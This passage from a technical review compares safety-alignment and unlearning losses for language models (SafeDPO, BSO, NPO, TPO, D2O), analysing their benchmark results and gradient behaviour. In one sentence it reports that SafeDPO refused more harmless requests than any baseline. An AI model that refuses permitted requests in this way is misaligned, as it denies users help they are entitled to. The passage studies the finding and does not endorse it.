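For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, based on Llama 2, for three passes through PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They then used it to generate one response to each of 798 test prompts. One model scored the responses for helpfulness and another scored them for harmfulness, called cost. A response with a cost of zero or less counted as harmless. GPT-4 judged the same responses separately.

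The table's helpfulness scale sets the reference model at 0 and DPO trained on the helpfulness ranking at 10. "Filtered" means Kim and colleagues removed every pair whose preferred response was unsafe, without swapping any. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models, and SACPO trains for helpfulness and safety in successive stages.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless by cost model | Harmless by GPT-4 |
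|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness ranking | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO, filtered | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| DPO, harmlessness ranking | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

SafeDPO had the highest safety scores from both judges and scored slightly higher on helpfulness than the two constrained methods. Training took about 23 minutes on 16 GPUs, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF and its two scoring models. Across three random seeds, SafeDPO's scores varied less than Safe RLHF's.

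The score of 100% comes from 798 trials with no harmful response, so the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about one in 270. The cost model also marked 25 of the same responses as harmful. Helpfulness is harder still to judge. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO 8.1 out of 10 on the helpfulness ranking and DPO 4.3, which reverses their order in the table. Kim and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to mark harmful answers as unhelpful, so they asked GPT-5.1 to compare only pairs in which both answers were safe. It preferred SafeDPO's answer 62% of the time. Human raters confirmed the gain in safety over the reference model but not a gain in helpfulness. In a separate test, SafeDPO refused more harmless requests than any baseline.

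The scores also depend on the scoring model. An older pair of models, closely related to those that Safe RLHF trains against, gave Safe RLHF a helpfulness score of 10 and SafeDPO 1.3. Kim and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that Safe RLHF had overfit to its own scoring models.

SafeDPO's safety varied little across model sizes. With the same settings, the cost model classified 96.4% of responses as harmless at 1.5 billion parameters, 95.5% at 3 billion, 97.2% at 7 billion, 97.9% at 8 billion and 97.0% at 13 billion. Helpfulness was between 4.3 and 4.9 for the four smaller models and 7.6 for the largest. The models come from different families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, so the figures don't isolate the effect of size.

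All of this testing used prompts similar to the training prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa compared methods on eight families of models with four other sets of harmful requests, and found both DPO and SafeDPO among the safest. SafeDPO's large lead over DPO in the table may depend on the ranking that DPO trains on, because the swap changes few pairs if the safe response is already ranked first in most of them.

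### Separating the swap from the margin

Kim and colleagues take the poor result for filtered DPO as evidence that removing bad pairs is not enough and that training must actively penalize unsafe responses, although filtered DPO also penalizes the unsafe response in every mixed pair that remains. Filtered DPO lacks the mixed pairs in which the harmful response was the more helpful one, and SafeDPO recovers those pairs by swapping the two responses.

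In a second set of experiments, Kim and colleagues added the same Δ term to the other versions of DPO. With Δ = 10, the cost model classified 62.1% of filtered DPO's responses as harmless, compared with 97.2% of SafeDPO's. The two runs differed only in the swapped pairs, which therefore account for the gap of about 35 percentage points. These pairs probably come from the prompts where safety training matters most, because a harmful answer is most useful when the user asks for something harmful.

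Adding Δ = 10 to DPO on the helpfulness ranking raised its share of harmless responses from 38.6% to 51.6%. Without a swap, the margin works in reverse when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. It lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.00005, which practically removes the pair. This leaves the filtered dataset plus the pairs of two unsafe responses, ranked by helpfulness. Filtered DPO with the same margin reached 62.1%, so those extra pairs seem to have lowered the harmless share by about 10 points. Discarding them is evidently better than teaching a model which of two unsafe responses is more helpful, but the experiment does not compare discarding them with penalizing both responses.

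With DPO trained on the harmlessness ranking, the same margin raised the harmless share from 76.8% to 93.9%, about 3 points short of SafeDPO, and raised helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. Kim and colleagues describe the gains from adding Δ to other versions of DPO as modest, but an increase of 17 points is hardly modest. The margin can improve harmlessness a lot when the data already put the safe response first.

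The margin Δ mattered less within SafeDPO itself. Kim and colleagues tried values of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the share of harmless responses was high at every value. Even with Δ = 0, SafeDPO was roughly as safe and as helpful as Safe RLHF. Helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50. They attribute this to the weight staying close to one, which leaves the unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues had linked to degeneration. They recommend values up to 10.

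This is plausible, but at Δ = 20 the weight is already close to one early in training, and it is almost identical to the weight at Δ = 50 until the margin approaches 17. Any real difference between those two runs would mean that many pairs had reached gaps of about 170 nats, far more than it takes to make a harmful response improbable. Measuring u_w and u_l directly would show which of the two responses had changed in probability.

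### BSO and a finite penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, criticize SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic and offer a derivation for it. BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, replaces the reward of −∞ with a finite penalty. An unsafe response has the reward r(x, y) − C, where C is a positive constant, and a safe one keeps r(x, y). For a safe response A and an unsafe response B, the best model then has the margin

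u_A − u_B = log [ p / (1 − p) ] + C,

where p is the share of judges who find A more helpful than B. If judges are evenly divided, the margin should be exactly C. An unsafe response keeps some probability in this solution, but very little if C is large.

BSO trains the model to match this target using a Bregman divergence. Bregman divergences measure how far one quantity is from another, and each is defined by a different convex function. Let R = exp(C − margin) for a mixed pair with the safe response preferred, and R = exp(−margin) for a pair with equal safety labels. Every choice of convex function gives the DPO bracket multiplied by a positive weight that depends on R. For the logistic choice, this weight is R / (1 + R), which is SafeDPO's weight with C in place of Δ.

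Nguyen and colleagues consider this weight too small because it never exceeds one, even when an unsafe response is far too likely. They want a weight that stays near DPO's one half at R = 1 but keeps growing with R. The table compares their options when the margin is 10 below its value at R = 1 (R = e¹⁰), at that value, and 10 above it (R = e⁻¹⁰). KLIEP and LSIF are older statistical methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions. The last two rows use a power divergence and a rescaled version of it, SBA, both with the adjustable constant λ set to 0.2.

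| Choice | Weight W(R) | R = e¹⁰ | R = 1 | R = e⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (SafeDPO) | R / (1 + R) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| KLIEP | R + 1 | 22,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| LSIF | 2R² + 2/R | 970 million | 4 | 44,000 |
| Power divergence | (λ + 1)(R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ)) | 195,000 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| SBA | (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ)) / 4 | 41,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues choose SBA because its weight equals DPO's at R = 1 and grows with R. They compare the weights only at R = 1 and as R grows. At small R, where a pair is already well separated, DPO's logistic weight almost disappears, but SBA's rises again. BSO therefore keeps pushing pairs that DPO would barely change, including pairs of two safe responses. BSO keeps DPO's bracket, so it is also a margin-only loss.

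Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both, ahead of SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF. With DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, it also led on both measures for the Llama model. But they chose C and λ for the Qwen model by trying 13 combinations on the same benchmark they used for the comparison, so some of BSO's advantage with that model may come from tuning.

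They tried values of C from 5 to 50. Low values left the model helpful but only slightly safer. C = 30 gave the best balance, with BSO slightly safer than SafeDPO, and results declined at C = 40 and above. The best value of λ was 0.2, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and above.

The size of the weights may explain this. At the start of training the margin is zero, so a mixed pair has R = e³⁰ when C is 30. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives it a weight of about 10¹⁵, while a pair of two safe responses has a weight of one half. At C = 50, the mixed pair's weight rises to about 3 × 10²⁵. Nguyen and colleagues limit the overall size of each update, but a single mixed pair can still outweigh all the pairs in its batch that teach helpfulness.

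They found that low values of C bring little safety, whereas SafeDPO had strong results at Δ = 0, even though both groups reordered the pairs in the same way. The smaller model could explain the difference. So could the SBA weight, which stays substantial on well-separated pairs of safe responses and could leave the mixed pairs with too little influence when C is low. Running SafeDPO on the Qwen model across the same values of C would help to decide between these explanations.

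### Whether the margin changes the best solution

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the best solution, but in BSO the same term determines it. Both results can be true because they apply to different data.

Suppose 30% of judges find a safe response, A, more helpful than an unsafe response, B. BSO's derivation uses these judgments unchanged, so A is preferred in 30% of the comparisons and B in 70%. With C = 10, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 10 + log(0.3/0.7), or 9.15. Raising C to 20 raises this margin to 19.15. SafeDPO swaps the labels in the 70% of comparisons where B was preferred, so A is preferred in all of them. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of Δ, so no finite margin minimizes it.

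In their experiments, however, Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs to get the effect of a very large C without putting a very large number into the loss. After the swap there is no finite target, and C affects training only through the weights, just as Δ does. BSO's theory explains where the margin comes from, but its finite solution does not describe the version they tested.

A finite penalty would differ little from an infinite one at the optimum. Kim and colleagues' proof includes a bound on the penalty needed to keep the total probability of unsafe responses below a chosen level. Suppose β is 0.1, at least one in a thousand of the reference model's responses is safe, and the goal is to produce no more than one unsafe response in a thousand. The penalty then has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest helpfulness rewards by only 1.4. A reward difference of 3 corresponds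 to a 95% chance that a judge will prefer the better response, so a penalty of 10 could well be enough. Real models fall short of this result because training stops early and covers few of the possible responses.

SafeDPO's invariance also requires perfect labels. If annotators reverse the safety labels of A and B one time in ten, B will sometimes be the preferred response even after the swap. The loss then reaches its minimum at a finite margin, which is 2.2 when Δ = 0 and 12.1 when Δ = 10. With noisy labels, Δ therefore changes the optimum, much as C does in BSO's theory.

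SafeDPO's guarantees would not carry over to IPO, contrary to what Kim and colleagues state when they suggest attaching their data rule and margin to IPO and other losses. IPO's squared loss is lowest at a fixed finite gap, and adding Δ would only increase that gap. Even the best solution would give a harmful response a positive probability, which would depend partly on the size of Δ.

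## Losses that use only the harmful response

SafeDPO discards every pair of two unsafe responses, and such pairs are common. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined a large version of PKU-SafeRLHF and found two unsafe responses in 47.1% of its pairs, one safe and one unsafe in 37.2%, and two safe ones in 15.7%. A loss that needs only the harmful response can also use the pairs with two unsafe responses, and developers don't have to find a good answer to each dangerous prompt.

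Most losses of this kind come from machine unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or copyrighted books.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, −log π_θ(y | x), on each text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the unwanted text, which is the same as lowering

L = log π_θ(y_h | x)

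where y_h is the harmful response. This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A fall in probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ reduces the loss as much as a fall from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, although the model will practically never write the response in either of the last two cases.

Gradient ascent pushes hardest against tokens that the model has already stopped producing. For a one-token response with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the token's score is 1 − p. This slope is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as p falls further.

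Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trained models with gradient ascent alone and called the result catastrophic collapse. General ability quickly dropped to zero and the models wrote gibberish. Forgetting also improved only briefly, then got worse. Zhang and colleagues compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the data, which would still write fluent sentences.

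### Unlikelihood training

An older loss has a lower bound and a push that fades. Welleck and colleagues proposed it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. At each step t they choose a set C_t of unwanted tokens, typically all the tokens already in the text except the correct next one. The loss, in the form given by *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023), is

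L_UL = −Σ_t Σ_{c ∈ C_t} log( 1 − p(c | x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the text before step t. The full objective adds α times this loss to the ordinary prediction loss, so that the correct token becomes more likely while the unwanted ones become less likely. Welleck and colleagues also have a version for whole sequences, which *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes. The model writes a continuation of its own, and the loss penalizes each token in it that belongs to a repeated phrase. Training alternates equally between these updates and ordinary ones.

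Each term in the sum is zero when the unwanted token's probability p is zero, and positive otherwise. The term's slope with respect to the token's score is p, so it is 0.5 at p = 0.5, the same as under gradient ascent, but only 0.01 at p = 0.01.

To use this loss for safety, a developer could put the next token of the harmful response into C_t at each step. Applying the loss to the whole response would not work, because a response with a log-probability of −150 is already so unlikely that −log(1 − π) is practically zero before training begins. However, the token-by-token version penalizes most heavily the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. In "look for the key in her desk", many of those are function words, which harmless answers also use.

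### NPO as DPO without the preferred response

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures the harmful response against its own starting probability. They begin with the DPO loss, −log σ(u_w − u_l), and treat the text to be forgotten as the rejected response. There is no preferred response, so they delete u_w. What remains is −log σ(−u_h), the simple absolute penalty introduced earlier. With r for the probability ratio π_θ(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x), and a scaling factor of 2/β in front, the NPO loss is

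L_NPO = (2/β) · log( 1 + r^β ).

Its gradient is

∇L_NPO = W · ∇ log π_θ(y_h | x), with W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, but with W fixed at 1. At the start of training r is 1, so W is also 1 and the two methods make the same first step. After that, W shrinks in NPO as the harmful response becomes less likely. The table shows W for three values of β.

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
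|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| 50 nats | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 nats | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so log((1 + r^β)/2) is approximately (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives log r, which is the gradient-ascent loss apart from a constant. At any fixed β above zero, the NPO loss cannot go below zero. With β = 0.1 it starts at 13.9, so it can fall by at most 13.9, even if the harmful response's probability reaches zero. The gradient-ascent loss falls by the same amount when the response's log-probability drops by 13.9 nats, and it can keep falling without limit.

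NPO's weight depends on the total fall in a response's log-probability, so its stopping point is sensitive to the response's length. With β = 0.1, training on a response nearly stops once its log-probability has fallen by 50 nats. That fall makes each token 92% less likely on average in a 20-token response but only 22% less likely in a 200-token response, so the model may still be able to write something very similar to the longer one. A smaller β would prolong training on the response but also bring the method closer to gradient ascent.

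### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves away from the starting model far more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression, a simple model that predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of an input's features. They assume that the examples to forget don't outnumber the features, that these examples are nearly unrelated (their inner products are small), and that training uses gradient descent with a fixed step size. After t steps, the distance from the starting model is proportional to t under gradient ascent, up to constants, and grows like log(1 + ct) under NPO, where c depends on β and the data.

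The reason is the shrinking weight. Let b be the change in the score of an unwanted label. Gradient ascent lowers b by roughly the same amount at every step. NPO's steps shrink in proportion to e^(βb), which gives

b = −(1/β) · log( 1 + βt )

if all the other constants are one. With β = 0.1, NPO lowers the score by 24 after 100 steps, 46 after 1,000 and 69 after 10,000. The corresponding figures for gradient ascent are 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

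NPO drifts more slowly, but it also moves arbitrarily far from the starting model if training continues, because the theorem's lower bound on its distance grows logarithmically, without limit. Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence is necessary and perhaps unavoidable, since unlearning tries to undo earlier training.

The theorem also gives no bound on damage to the model's other answers, which is the drift that matters most to developers. It measures distance only by how much the model's scores on the forgotten examples have changed. Its assumption that examples are nearly unrelated excludes much of the effect that an update against one text has on others. In language models, this effect makes the probabilities of good and bad responses fall together. The theorem is a good reason to expect that NPO gives developers more time to stop training, but it does not show how much the model's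 other answers will have worsened by then.

A small synthetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly fills the gap. They trained a simple classifier, then had it forget 200 examples and keep 1,000 others. Gradient ascent pushed the predictions on the kept examples further and further from those of a classifier trained on these examples alone, even when they added ordinary training on the kept examples. With the same addition, NPO's error on the kept examples rose slowly and then levelled off, although its learning rate was ten times as high.

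### Forgetting invented authors

The main test of NPO in 2024 used TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark from Maini and colleagues with 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers for each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from this data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), training for ten epochs in each case.

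The ideal result is a model that behaves like one trained only on the remaining authors. The benchmark has two main measures:

- Forget quality compares the unlearned model with such a retrained model. For each forgotten question, it takes the probability of several wrong answers relative to a correct one. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the two models' distributions of this ratio. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.
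- Model utility combines nine scores for questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general world knowledge. It uses the harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls the total down sharply.

At 1%, some of the older methods reached a p-value above 0.05, and three versions of NPO had nearly perfect forget quality with competitive utility. Gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then deteriorated quickly. At 5%, only the NPO-based methods exceeded 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the authors that the model should remember, combined meaningful forgetting with high utility.

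Zhang and colleagues then increased the share of authors to be forgotten. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the threshold at 20% and 30%. At 50% its p-value fell to about 0.001, but raising the retain loss's weight to 5 brought it back above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. At 90%, a weight of 12 had the same result. In these tests they measured forgetting only on the authors in the standard 10% set, as a proxy for the rest.

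The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. In the 10% task, forget quality rose as the weight on the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, but was lower at 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model trained with both losses answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong details, much as a model never trained on them might. The retain loss differs from a support term because it trains the model on answers to other prompts and does not reward any particular answer to the prompt being unlearned.

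The forgetting results are weaker than "meaningful" suggests, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models, which doesn't establish that they are alike. The comparison also shows each method at the epoch with its best forget quality, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. But choosing the best epoch helps gradient ascent most, since its peak is so brief, and NPO still came out well ahead.

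### Larger forget sets and selected tokens

NPO without a retain loss is much less robust. When Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran it on the 5% task in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They suspected that NPO damages the model because it lowers the probability of every word in an unwanted answer. If the answer gives an author's place of birth, for example, only the name of the city is private, and the words "was born in" also occur in answers that the model should keep.

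One experiment applied NPO only to words that GPT-4 had marked as unwanted. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the remaining words even though the loss no longer targeted them. Adding ordinary training on the remaining words slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the NPO term. A token's probability depends on its own score and on the scores of all other tokens, so NPO can lower it by raising the others. Their method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), acts on the unwanted token's score directly:

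L_TPO = −(2/β) · log σ( β · (z_ref − z_θ) ) − log π_θ(general words | x)

where z_θ is the average score of the unwanted words under the model in training and z_ref the same average under the reference model. On TOFU, TPO kept over 85% of utility when forgetting 1% or 5% of the data, and 70% at 10%, with high forget quality. The unlearned model can still change other scores, because the same parameters produce them all, but it departed less from the reference model than NPO did.

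Choosing tokens has limits on MUSE, a harder benchmark where the task is to forget a collection of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Zhou and colleagues also tested SimNPO, a version of NPO that uses no reference model. Each score measures how closely a model's answers match the correct ones. Without a retain loss, models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TPO scored no higher than 1.2 on questions about the material they were supposed to keep, compared with 54.6 (news) and 69.4 (books) for the original models. The table shows the results with a retain loss. "Forget" refers to questions about the unwanted material, where lower is better, and "keep" to questions about the rest.

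| Method, with retain loss | News: forget | News: keep | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained model | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| TPO | 54.7 | 43.7 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

On the books, SimNPO retained five times as much knowledge as NPO and removed the unwanted material almost as completely. Its advantage on the news is less convincing because it also retained more of the unwanted articles. TPO came closest to the retrained model on a separate test of whether an attacker could tell which texts the model had trained on. TPO scored well below SimNPO on retained knowledge of the books, though Zhou and colleagues call the two comparable. The retain loss mattered more on this benchmark than the choice among the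 three NPO-style losses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether a loss that only lowers the probability of certain responses also trains the model towards particular alternatives. They ran NPO on the 5% TOFU task with two small Llama models for 70 steps, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps. They calculated that, at every checkpoint, an NPO update would make the final model's answers to held-out questions more likely. Some movement towards those answers is inevitable, since training ended there, but the consistency suggests that NPO steers the model towards stable targets that no one chose. This fits the squeezing effect. The measurement does not show whether the targets are good answers.

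Wang and colleagues separated the two parts of the DPO gradient and found that the part that pushes against the rejected response does not follow the same pattern. On prompts like those in training, it did not clearly move the model towards the final answers. On related but different prompts, it moved the model away from the final answers early in training and towards them later. Results for NPO alone are therefore a poor guide to how a penalty behaves when the loss also rewards a preferred response.

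### D2O and the model's own responses

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), the method of Duan and colleagues, uses human labels only for harmful responses but supplies something to contrast them with. They argue that human-labelled preferred responses are often poor, and a classifier marked 8% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF as toxic. D2O replaces them with responses sampled from the model itself:

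L_D2O = −log σ( (β/K) · Σ_i log [ π_θ(y_i | x) / π_ref(y_i | x) ] − α · log [ π_θ(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x) ] )

where y₁ to y_K are the model's own responses. The general form allows a different reference model for each half of the loss, but in the experiments both are the original model, and α and β are both 0.1. The loss then becomes −log σ(ū − u_h), with ū for the average u of the model's own responses.

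In this form, D2O has no absolute penalty. If ū and u_h both fall by 5, the loss stays the same, as in DPO. D2O differs in that K responses share a single margin, so one bad sample among eleven contributes only an eleventh of the upward push, and the weight depends on the average of all eleven.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one harmful response and 11 of the model's own. To make the model's own responses safer, they sampled them with one of 11 moral instructions before the prompt, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous or illegal, then removed the instructions for training. Two scoring models rated the results for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's. The win rate counts only clear wins, so a model that often ties can have a low win rate.

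| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent, balanced with truthful answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-type loss on the harmful responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO with human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Supervised training on the model's own responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
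| DPO with the model's own responses as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

The NPO-type loss did about as well as DPO on the human-labelled pairs, although it never used the preferred responses, so those responses added little to safety in this dataset. Both methods made the model less helpful by a similar amount.

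D2O reduced harmfulness much further. On 200 prompts, two human annotators also judged it less harmful than both Alpaca and DPO trained on the full dataset, and about as helpful as that DPO model. Without the moral instructions, however, it was nearly as harmful as Alpaca, presumably because its own responses were then too similar to the harmful ones to provide a useful contrast. D2O needs no human-labelled preferred responses, but it relies on the moral instructions to make the model's own responses better than the harmful ones.

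On another model, Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select higher-quality samples. This raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 but barely changed harmfulness, which went from −15.13 to −15.35.

Duan and colleagues interpret the gradient-ascent result as catastrophic unlearning, which seems doubtful. The model's harmfulness and helpfulness scores stayed close to Alpaca's, and so did its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (38.63 compared with 38.61). A collapsed model's scores would be quite different. The training was probably too weak, or the truthful answers limited its effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gradient ascent at full strength. It also includes no MMLU score for the NPO-type loss, so it does not show whether that loss damaged general ability.

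### Facts to forget and behaviour to prevent

Apart from Duan and colleagues' experiment, this evidence for NPO comes from removing facts and texts, which is not the aim of safety training. TOFU measures success against a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten, and a model never trained on an invented author cannot describe that author correctly. Harmful behaviour has no comparable standard, because a model never trained on response B in the diary example can still infer that a key might be in a desk from other training data about keys, desks and sisters.

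Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the answers it was later trained to forget, so those answers started out unusually likely. Other models wrote the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, and many of them may already be improbable under the model being trained. Lowering the log-probability of such a response by another 50 nats need not change what the model writes. The reduction matters only if it also lowers the probability of harmful responses that the model would produce, so samples from the model itself may be better targets.

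Selecting tokens also becomes harder. An annotator can mark the city in a sentence about an author's birth, but the harm in B lies in the plan as a whole, and words such as "key", "desk" and "afterwards" are harmless on their own. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their work on specific sequences from attempts to remove an entire area of hazardous knowledge.

The most important difference between unlearning and safety training is what should replace the unwanted response. On TOFU, NPO succeeds when the model gives a fluent answer with different details. In the diary example, such an answer could be advice to look for the key in her schoolbag. For a dangerous request, "I don't know" can be a good answer. Zhang and colleagues criticize DPO because its models often gave that answer, even to commonsense questions, but they accept that it may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent undesirable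 output. NPO doesn't specify a replacement, and a later safety objective, DOOR, combines an NPO term with a term for safe responses.

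## Does a penalty on the harmful response hold up the preferred one?

A developer who adds an absolute penalty such as NPO's to DPO wants the harmful response to become less likely. It is tempting to expect a second benefit, that the preferred response will stop losing probability. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The preferred response can lose probability because a margin-only loss leaves the absolute levels of both responses free.
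2. An absolute penalty ties down the level of the harmful response.
3. The margin links the two responses, so tying down one level ties down the other.

A penalty on the harmful response does not prevent the preferred one from becoming less likely, because DPO only pushes the margin u_w − u_l up and the penalty only pushes u_l down. If the loss instead held the margin at 5 and u_l at −5, u_w would have to be zero. For DPO plus −log σ(−u_l), the loss falls from 0.013 to 0.00005 when (u_w, u_l) moves from (0, −5) to (−5, −15), even though, with β at 0.1, the preferred response becomes about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely.

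The preferred response does not necessarily gain any of the probability that the harmful one loses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that this probability can shift to responses outside the training data.

### An example with three tokens

The earlier invented example with "No", "Never" and "Yes" can also show what a penalty adds if we give each token's unembedding (its output vector) two numbers instead of one. The model can answer with only these three tokens. "No" is the preferred response, and "Never" stands in for the harmful one. The training step changes only the hidden embedding h and is small enough for a first-order calculation.

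A DPO step moves h by the difference between the vectors of "No" and "Never", which is (0, −1). This changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and 0. The change in a token's log-probability is its score change minus the probability-weighted average score change, which is −0.8 here. The table shows the results, along with the effects of a penalty of strength λ on "Never" and a supervised term of strength μ on "No".

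| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Probability before the step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change from DPO | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Added by the penalty on "Never" | −0.6λ | −1.8λ | +1.8λ |
| Added by the supervised term on "No" | +0.4μ | +0.6μ | −1.0μ |

The penalty lowers the probability of "No" further. It makes "Never" less likely by moving h away from that token's vector, and the vector for "No" points in much the same direction. The vector for "Yes" lies on the other side, so "Yes" gains the probability that the other two lose.

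The DPO row is the sum of the other two with λ and μ both set to 1, so DPO already combines a push up on "No" with a push down on "Never". The first contributes +0.4 to the change for "No", and the second contributes −0.6. A penalty strengthens the push down, which lowers "No" further. Adding −log σ(−u_l) to DPO is equivalent at the start of training to adding a penalty with λ = 1, and the changes become −0.8 for "No", −3.0 for "Never" and +2.6 for "Yes". With a step one tenth as large, DPO alone would take "No" from 0.60 to 0.59 and "Yes" from 0.30 to 0.32. With the penalty, "No" would drop to 0.54 and "Yes" would reach 0.38.

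"No" keeps its probability if μ is at least 0.5 + 1.5λ, so a developer who strengthens the penalty must also strengthen the support. At exactly that value of μ, the probability of "No" does not change, so all the probability that "Never" loses goes to "Yes", which gains 0.3 + 0.3λ. Supporting the preferred response therefore does not by itself prevent an unwanted third response from becoming more likely.

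The example leaves out changes to the output vectors. If only those vectors changed, the penalty on "Never" would raise the probability of "No" and slightly lower that of "Yes", because the freed probability would go mainly to the token that was already most likely. The example therefore shows that a penalty can lower the probability of the preferred response, but not how often it does.

### When the expectation is right

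A penalty on the harmful response can raise the probability of the preferred response without directly targeting it. This can happen when the preferred response is already dominant, as a standard refusal might be for a plainly dangerous request, because the probability removed from the harmful response can shift to it.

The other favourable case is when the harmful and preferred responses are dissimilar. If "Yes" is the harmful response and "No" the preferred one, with the same three tokens and probabilities as before, a penalty on "Yes" changes the log-probability of "No" by +1.0λ, "Never" by +1.8λ and "Yes" by −2.6λ. The preferred response becomes more likely without any support term, as does the similar answer "Never". This fits the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, where pairs of a clear refusal and a clear non-refusal did not cause displacement.

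Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g_l that of the rejected response's. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

Δ log π(y_w) = C · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l )

Δ log π(y_l) = C · ( g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

where C is a positive number that contains the step size, β and the weight of the pair. The inner product g_w · g_l appears in both lines, so the change in each response depends on the gradient of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls. If it lies between them, both responses move in the same direction: down when g_l is the longer gradient, up when g_w is.

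These formulas also show what a penalty does. Multiply the push against the harmful response by a strength s, with s = 1 for plain DPO. A penalty raises s to 1 + λ, and a support term brings it back to (1 + λ)/(1 + μ). When the inner product is positive,

- the preferred response rises if s < ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l);
- the harmful response falls if s > (g_w · g_l) / ‖g_l‖².

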